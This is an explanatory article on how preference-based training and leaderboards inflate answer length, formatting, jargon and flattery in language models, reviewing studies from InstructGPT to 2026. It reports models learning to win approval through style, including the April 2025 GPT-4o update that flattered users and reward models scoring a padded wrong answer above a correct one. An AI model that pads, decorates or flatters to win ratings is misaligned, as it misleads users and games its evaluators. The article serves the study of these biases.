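# Verbosity, formatting and style inflation when AI models are selected by preference

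## How preferences are used to train and rank language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can answer a prompt in many ways, and most everyday prompts have no reference answer to grade against. Developers therefore ask people or other language models which of two answers they prefer. They use these choices to train models and decide which version to release, and cite them in marketing. Such a choice is a form of *approval*, in which the rater judges an answer on sight, with a vote, a rating or a thumbs-up, without checking its later consequences.

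Raters tend to prefer answers that are longer, more heavily formatted, warmer and more confident. These are traits of *style*, which is anything that can change in an answer while its content stays the same. *Style inflation* is the growth of these traits from one model version to the next without a matching gain in quality. It can happen when developers keep selecting for what raters like. How much has occurred, and how far it can be corrected, depends on how raters' choices are turned into scores and how those scores are used to produce models.

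### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale, and a model produces two answers, A and B. A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label "A preferred" make up one item of *preference data*.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to save time, had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt, since ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so their labels were informative but quite noisy.

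The usual tool for turning choices into numbers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that suits the ranking of sports teams. Each competitor has a strength score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The difference a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, the difference is 0.5, the odds are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, and A should win 62% of the time.

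Leaderboards usually rescale these numbers to resemble chess Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). The conversion multiplies the log-odds difference by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so A's lead of 0.5 becomes 87 points.

| Score difference (log-odds) | Odds of winning | Chance of winning | Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|---|
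| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2.3 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 400 |

A lead that looks respectable on a leaderboard can be small in practice. A model that is 17 points ahead of another loses to it almost half the time. The scores also have no natural zero, since adding 100 to all of them changes none of the predictions.

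In training, the competitors are answers, and people can't vote on every answer a model might write, so a *reward model* computes a score from the text itself. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model with 6 billion parameters, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjusted it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For each pair, this means minimizing a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.7, the loss is 0.47 if the rater picked A and 0.97 if the rater picked B, so the less probable choice changes the reward model more.

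The finished reward model predicted the choices of raters outside its training data 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which raters agreed with one another. But each label records only which answer the rater preferred, not why. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, and that more data does not solve this problem. A feature that often accompanies good answers can be impossible to distinguish from one that makes them good.

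### From a score to a model

The language model being trained is called a *policy*, a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy repeatedly generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this step. No person reviews the answers during this process, which keeps costs down but makes the reward model's mistakes matter more.

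Left to itself, the loop would drift towards any text that happens to score well, including text unlike anything the raters ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, and maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

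Under this objective, the optimal policy gives each answer its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes the two answers about bread, with their scores of 1.2 and 0.7, equally often. With β = 1, the optimal policy favors A at odds of 1.65 to 1, the same as the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1, so a mild preference among the raters becomes near-certainty in the model. Real training stops short of this optimum, but it still exaggerates a small average preference more when the penalty is weaker.

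The method worked very well by its own standard. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time at the largest size. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some of the gain was clearly in substance. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. But Ouyang and colleagues also list "long hedging answers to simple questions" as a remaining fault. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, it described the model as "often excessively verbose" and partly blamed trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive".

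Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If that policy equals the starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled, then an answer's reward must equal β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses nothing except the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy alone:

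−log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here A is the preferred answer, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO did at least as well as PPO in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It still relies on the same preference data and Bradley-Terry assumption, so the model can learn any bias in the raters' choices.

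Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the language model. The starting model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, by the reward model's scores. Intuitively, the fresh answer has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of them all. Four samples give a win rate of up to 80%, and sixteen give up to 94%. The KL divergence, which measures drift from the starting model, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for sixteen samples. Several studies that Beirami and colleagues cite found that best-of-n matches or beats reinforcement learning on the trade-off between win rate and drift. Developers can also train the model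 on the chosen answers, as Meta did with Llama 2.

### Ranking finished models

Training requires scores for individual answers. Two kinds of ranking provide scores for whole models, which customers, journalists and developers want.

One kind relies on an *LLM judge*, a language model that takes the place of the human rater. The most relevant example here is AlpacaEval. As *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the tested model and a fixed reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. The reference model scores 50% against itself.

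In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, as often as humans agreed with each other. They also found biases. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and the other model judges were less consistent. They also padded 23 answers, each containing a numbered list, with a reworded copy of that list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time.

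Those figures are from 2023, and judges have changed since. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and found it below 0.011 in all 21 judges tested, far less than the effects in the older studies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) still found a bias in some judges. On pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, three judges, including a Llama model, preferred the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. The two studies measure the bias in different ways, and the first used a single rubric, so its low numbers may not hold for every judge on every task.

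Chatbot Arena, which Berkeley researchers opened in April 2023, collects votes from the public instead. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. The site later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. It has grown from 240,000 votes in early 2024 to more than 82 million.

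Arena has no fixed reference model. Each model meets many opponents, and a raw win rate would flatter one that drew weak ones. According to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the site therefore fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes at once, by logistic regression, and gives extra weight to pairs that it shows rarely. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) regards this as the natural use of the formula and its use in reward models as less straightforward. The numbers show why. By January 2024 a model on Arena had some 8,000 votes on average, whereas an answer in OpenAI's ranking data took part in eight comparisons at most, and a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared with anything. It has only the features of the text to go on. (Both AlpacaEval and Arena have since added scores that hold length or style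 fixed.)

### Where preference selects

Preferences guide the choice among answers in training, among candidate versions before release, and among products on leaderboards and in the market. RLHF, DPO and best-of-n belong to the training stage.

Using preferences to choose among versions of a model gets less attention than training on them, but is just as routine. OpenAI used reward-model scores even to choose the supervised model from which InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more public case from April 2025. An update to GPT-4o had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the training reward. Before launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response,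 found that the model now flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it within days. User approval had helped produce this fault, so a test based on user approval was poorly suited to catching it.

Developers make the same kind of choice on Arena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there in a single month before it released Llama 4. Picking the top scorer from such a group is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of answers. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest of their noisy scores would overstate the winner's strength. LMArena has defended pre-release testing by saying that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so no model can prepare for them. That is a fair reply to the charge that models memorize the test, but a weaker reply to the charge that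 they are fitted to voters' tastes, which may not change when the prompts do.

The public ranking then influences the earlier stages of model development. LMArena shares part of its voting data with model providers, and in 2025 it told users that their votes had already changed "how models are trained, which ones get released". Arena also earns money from this work, and its *$100M in eight months* reports annualized revenue of $100 million within eight months of launching its service for businesses.

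At any of these points, a score can rise because the answers got better, because they came to look the way raters like, or because one trait changed along with another (a *correlated response*), and the votes don't show which. In *Does style matter?*, LMSYS, the group that then ran Arena, asks which is better, a model that is accurate but terse or one whose answers are weaker on substance but long, flowery and nicely formatted. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible, a difference of about 310 Elo-style points for the same model. Some of the extra detail may have been useful.

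## When a preference for longer answers is a bias

GPT-4 Turbo's higher win rate when it writes longer answers could come from a flaw in the judge or from better answers. To tell which, it helps to distinguish length, information and verbosity, which people often confuse. *Length* is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). *Information* is what an answer adds that the reader can use, and *verbosity* is the use of words that add nothing.

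Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale, and the short answer is that its starch slowly recrystallizes after baking. A writer could double the length of this answer by adding that a refrigerator speeds up the process and a freezer nearly stops it, or by restating the question and making the point about starch twice. Both longer answers are equally long, but a rater has good reason to prefer only the one about the refrigerator and freezer to the short answer. *Length bias* is a preference for a longer answer when the extra content does not justify that preference.

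The natural test is to hold the content fixed, change the length and see whether the judgement changes. Zheng and colleagues did this by padding lists with reworded copies of themselves. An ideal judge would lean slightly towards the unpadded version, since padding wastes the reader's time. But a judge that always chose the shorter answer would also pass, so a fair experiment also needs pairs in which the shorter answer lacks something that matters. *Judging the Judges* included both kinds of pair. All five of its model judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one in at least 88% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude did so without favoring padding, whereas the other three responded to length as well as content.

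### Hard cases

Holding content fixed requires a decision about what counts as content.

Preferring a longer proof to a shorter one of the same theorem is not a bias if the extra steps let the reader check the result. This justification applies only to readers who can follow the steps, since others can hardly tell valid algebra from nonsense.

If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is a complete answer. A paragraph on how the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne led to a new city adds true facts, but it is no use to someone doing a crossword. Whether extra facts are useful depends on what the user wanted, which a rater who did not write the prompt can only guess.

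For a summary, length is part of the task. A longer summary usually covers more, and at the extreme it is the original document. If nobody has set a target length, each rater must decide how much brevity is worth. A rater who favors the longer summary may simply care more about coverage than the developer does.

An unrequested safety warning is perhaps the hardest case. In an answer about cleaning a bathroom, a warning against mixing bleach with ammonia may be the most valuable sentence for a reader who doesn't know the danger, but padding for one who does. Its value depends on what the reader does after reading the answer, and raters judge the answer before that happens.

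Bias is fairly easy to establish when the longer answer's extra words only repeat something, but much harder when they add something, as they do in most real pairs of answers.

### Adjusting for length

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the first large attempt to deal with this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models on human comparisons to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens. The models still learned to write longer summaries, because labelers preferred them.

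To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices, using the identity of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In effect it is the Bradley-Terry formula with one more term:

log-odds(A beats B) = a − b + γ log(length of A / length of B)

Here γ measures how strongly labelers' choices correlate with length. When the lengths are equal, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the last term vanishes and the remaining terms give the predicted preference at equal length. With this correction, the preference for the trained models over the human-written summaries dropped by about 5%, and the largest model still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

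Stiennon and colleagues treat length as a confounding factor and not simply a bias, which seems right. The trained models improved most on coverage, which is how much of the post's important material a summary includes, and longer summaries have more room for it. If some of the extra words carried important points, correcting for length removes real quality along with any bias.

A smaller check in the same work gives cleaner evidence. People edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. The labelers preferred the edit 88.6% of the time when it made the summary longer and 76.2% of the time when it made it shorter. The lengthening edits may just have been better. But on the same pairs, the largest reward model scored the edit higher 89.2% of the time when it lengthened the summary, about the same as the labelers, and only 66.0%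 of the time when it shortened it, about ten points below them.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) addressed this problem by instructing labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and choose the summary that made better use of its budget. Under this instruction, length had no significant effect on their choices. At least some of the preference for long summaries may therefore come from instructions that don't specify the desired length.

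The issue is older than language models. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) found that highly trained raters gave longer essays higher marks even after allowing for the writers' language proficiency. Researchers on writing assessment still disagree about whether length is part of good writing or a distraction from it.

Changing the length on purpose is more informative than a regression. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers compare legal documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. They instructed Claude to make each document excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. The lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer document in 99.3% of comparisons. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their pairs again. The excellent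 document stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, these figures separate the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q:

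50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

The solution is L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the excellent document's original advantage was associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues do not call all of it bias, since the longer documents may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed more than their length. But the original comparisons suggest that the lawyers used length as a shortcut, because the size of the length gap barely mattered. They chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words and 65.7% of the time when it was at least 962. If they were rewarding extra analysis, larger gaps should usually have had a larger effect.

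### Model judges compared with people

When the judge is a language model, its choices can be compared with human choices to check for bias. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative writing prompts, using 100 answers per prompt from the same small model. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers point out that this does not prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

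They therefore turned to existing human choices between pairs of conversations with an assistant, and measured how much more often the judge disagrees with people when people chose the shorter one:

bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people chose longer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. A judge that copied human choices perfectly, including any length bias, would score zero, so the score measures a judge's length bias relative to people's. Random errors in people's choices can also raise the score. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and people pick the worse answer a quarter of the time at random. A judge that was always right would disagree with people in 33% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and in 18% of those where they chose the longer one, so it would score 0.15 with no bias. GPT-4's score is well above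 that, but part of it could come from noisy labels.

Ties help separate bias from a justified preference for longer answers, because they are cases where people saw no difference worth a vote. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, the judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of the cases where annotators called a tie and the judge did not. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Judges also varied. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored them about 2 points less, so even small models can evidently avoid excess length bias.

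### Long and wrong

Human judgments are an imperfect standard, so it helps to have answers whose faults are known in advance. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to 40 general questions, with various planted errors and at lengths of about 100 or 50 words. They edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. They paired every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude 1 and 377 online crowd workers judged these comparisons, and 20 experts with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings.

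| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

All four groups preferred long correct answers to short correct ones. This alone doesn't show bias, since 100 words can hold more useful advice than 50. A better test is whether they preferred long answers with errors to short correct ones. Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, so they would choose the flawed answer about 58% of the time. Experts rated them 137 points below, and would choose the correct answer about 69% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 1 also rated long answers with major errors below short correct ones, but they rated long answers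 with several minor errors above the short correct ones.

The crowd's ratings are close together, partly because the workers were inconsistent, and the experts' ratings are based on few comparisons. Still, a separate round supports the idea that the crowd hardly checked facts. When asked only about accuracy, crowd workers rated short answers with major errors 955 and short correct answers 963.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT and labelled the answers sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% to be verbose. Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted answers from the forum. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.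 They also failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers as incorrect.

These figures only partly support the claim they became well known for, that people fall for long answers. The programmers preferred the human answers in 65% of cases, and rated them as more correct, more concise and more useful. ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in politeness and polish, so the study can't isolate the effect of length. It does show that longer answers can be worse in a field where people can check them. In a more recent example from medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers in comparisons on clinical cases were systematically longer, and that higher preference scores were associated with lower ratings on safety-critical criteria.

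### Why raters favor length

Raters might favor longer answers because they learn more from them. They might also take length as a sign of effort or expertise. Or checking an answer might take too much time or work, so they rely on something easier to see. The last two explanations are compatible, since a rater who can't spare the time to check needs some other sign of quality.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating the effects of information and appearance on people's judgments. The researchers showed 179 participants questions with a language model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer to each question stayed the same, but its explanation was either long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words)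 or absent, leaving only a statement of about 9 words. They also varied how sure the model sounded, independently of length.

Participants trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and answers with long explanations most of all. But long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a random correct answer above a random incorrect one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. For judging correctness, the added words reassured participants without informing them. The explanations may have had other value, such as teaching the reader something, and the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to evaluate them. Experts might have used the same explanations well, as they can with the steps of a proof.

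*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answer, whether the answer was right or wrong, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question.

In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three models to be concise and had one of them, Qwen3-8B, compare the concise answers with ordinary ones. It judged the concise answer more expert in only 25.6% of cases and more helpful in 23.2%. In tests with one of the models, asking for answers that were both concise and expert restored the impression of expertise, but the judge no longer rated them more concise than ordinary answers. The study shows an association between length and apparent expertise. It doesn't show that length misleads people, since shorter answers do leave things out and no people took part.

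The evidence on the effort of checking is more indirect. In Wu and Aji's experiment, experts rated a long answer 270 points lower when it had several major errors and 138 points lower when it had several minor ones. Crowd workers lowered their ratings by nearly the same amount for both, 66 and 59 points. A careful reader can easily catch a major error such as absurd advice about coffee, but has to search to catch a minor one such as an invented name. The experts may therefore have penalized what they could easily check, but major errors are also worse, which would explain the pattern just as well. Kabir and colleagues observed that programmers often missed errors when finding them meant running code or reading long documentation. Yet they found no significant link between a programmer's expertise in a topic and missing errors in it, so knowledge alone may not be enough if people don't take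 the time. None of these studies gave the same raters the same answers with and without an easy way to check them, which would settle the question.

### When users want the detail

Many users want longer answers, and a rater who chooses longer answers for them may be judging well. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to remove length bias but leaves open whether preference and length should be entirely unrelated. Thorough explanations are often better than vague ones, and users sometimes ask explicitly for detail.

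The best data on what users want come from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They reanalyzed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models in late 2023. Of the 12 text features they measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. When two answers to the same prompt differed in length by one standard deviation, the longer one scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, with the other features and the model held constant. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference on average (0.05 points).

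In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in later conversations, so for them the weight on length is at least partly a real and fairly stable taste. But the median answer in the data was only 57 words long, and wanting more than that does not mean wanting 500 words. A model trained on such ratings cannot learn when people stop wanting more detail unless the data include answers that are too long.

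Longer answers also seemed more factual to the participants, while the density of numbers and names had almost no link with how factual an answer seemed. A longer answer with the same density contains more facts in total, so the participants were not necessarily mistaking style for factuality.

The preference for longer answers can also be slight. In the human choices that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Most pairs hardly differed in length, so raters had little chance to favor longer or shorter answers.

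Users can still say they want something that doesn't serve them well. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes two small studies of people asking an AI system about their health. In one, the system gave long answers that included questions for the user, and only one of ten participants answered the questions directly. Nearly everyone in the other study did. Participants who got the long answers scanned them more often and sometimes missed the questions, but when interviewers asked about the length, they tended to say they valued it.

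## Formatting, tone and expressed confidence

Two answers of the same length can still differ in formatting, warmth and expressed confidence, and raters respond to these traits too. Formatting is the easiest to study, because a program can remove the bold type from an answer without changing its words. Expressed confidence is the hardest, because adding "I'm not sure" changes both the tone of an answer and the information it gives.

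### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first counted how often formatting appeared in preferred and rejected answers. In about 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, 38.8% of preferred answers contained lists, compared with 31.7% of rejected ones, and 7.6% contained bold text, compared with 4.5%. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the gap for bold text was much wider, at 42.8% compared with 16.8%. But stronger models may also format more, so better content may explain part of these gaps.

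To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues took answers that had a feature and removed only that feature, producing 200 pairs per feature. They showed the pairs to GPT-4 Turbo and several open models that score or compare answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
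|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |

All five favored bold text, but they split on emojis, so a general preference for decoration can't explain the results. Training data explain some of them. In the data used to train FsfairX, emojis appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones, yet the reward model chose the version without emojis 85% of the time. Training had turned a small difference in a small share of the examples into a strong preference against emojis.

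Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the score of an unbiased judge, which seems too strict because formatting can help readers. Numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking, and bold text helps a hurried reader find the result. Formatting does harm when it outweighs something more important. In two of their examples, GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but preferred A when A had extra formatting. In one of these, the question asked for the length of a building's shadow and both answers were correct, so the switch did little harm.

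Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give a worse example. They compare two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One was long, used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone", while the other was short, plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap gives the wrong answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred, which is practically a tie. But best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer, however small the margin.

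### How little data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately trained reward models to prefer formatting. They started from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained the formatting being tested. A reward model trained on the rest was close to neutral, choosing bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0%. They then added pairs of otherwise identical answers in which the formatted one was labeled as preferred. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 pairs), the preference for bold text rose to 88.0%. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%, and even 0.14% raised it to 71.5%.

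The Bradley-Terry loss may explain why so few pairs are enough. When two answers contain the same words, only formatting can make their scores differ. Each planted pair raises the reward for formatting, and the other pairs contain no formatting that could lower it. Ordinary preference data are messier, but bold text can be rare there too. It appears in only about 2% of answers in the 700,000 pairs used to train FsfairX, so a small group of raters who strongly prefer it could have a large effect.

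Selecting answers with a reward model then makes the preferred formatting more common in the language model's output. In best-of-n sampling with a reward model that favored bold text and lists, the share of Llama 3 answers with bold text rose from 42.8% for a single sample to 51.9% for the best of 256. The share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Repeated training had a larger effect. In each round of iterative DPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. The updated model then begins the next round. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 without preference training. All figures are percentages.

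| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

The one-round and three-round runs used the same number of prompts, so the extra formatting came from the repeated rounds rather than from more data. Three rounds also tripled the win rate, while the math score rose by less than four points and scores on harder math and on coding hardly changed. The model may have become more helpful in ways that these tests don't measure. But formatting can still raise a win rate that has been adjusted for length, and these figures can't show how much of the gain came from formatting.

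A model can learn to use bold text often even if nobody deliberately introduces a preference for it. Another team had applied iterative DPO to the same starting model, using a reward model trained on ordinary preference data, and the resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of answers.

### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) varied five features one at a time: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. A language model that rewrites an answer to add jargon will probably change other things too, so the researchers had it add the feature in one rewrite and then remove it in a second. They compared these two versions because both had the quirks of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude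 3.7 Sonnet) also judged the pairs.

The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disliked what the reward model favored. Lists were the exception, because the reward models chose them about as often as people did and disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. Judged by human taste, the models' strong preference for lists was hardly a bias. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

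Reward models can learn to favor jargon even when people don't want it. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was labeled the better one 54.4% of the time. Yet when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people tended to prefer the one with less of it. Technical terms may often accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, and a reward model can learn to give higher scores for the terms themselves.

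LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, and people chose it in about half. The experiment may understate how often real users prefer flattery, because the people in it read flattery meant for an imaginary user who thought, for example, that modern art is lazy. A compliment probably works better on the person who receives it. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users liked and which turned out to flatter them.

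### One research idea in many styles

Research ideas are a harder test for a judge because their quality is difficult to check and easy to oversell. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and made 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for instance by making the idea wordy, grandiose or overconfident. Others changed the substance by removing support, introducing a logical flaw or adding information. Human annotators checked 320 of the style rewrites and found that 93.1% preserved the substance.

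Ji and colleagues measured style sensitivity as the average absolute difference between a judge's score for a styled version and its score for a plain paraphrase. It was 0.566 across four general-purpose judges. The measure ignores direction, so it shows that style changed the scores but not that hype raised them. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185, and some of that may be justified, since a grandiose description can be less clear. Feasibility scores changed by 0.702, which is harder to justify because feasibility shouldn't depend on wording. When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas, style changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30, so wording alone would decide several places if a laboratory could test only 30 ideas.

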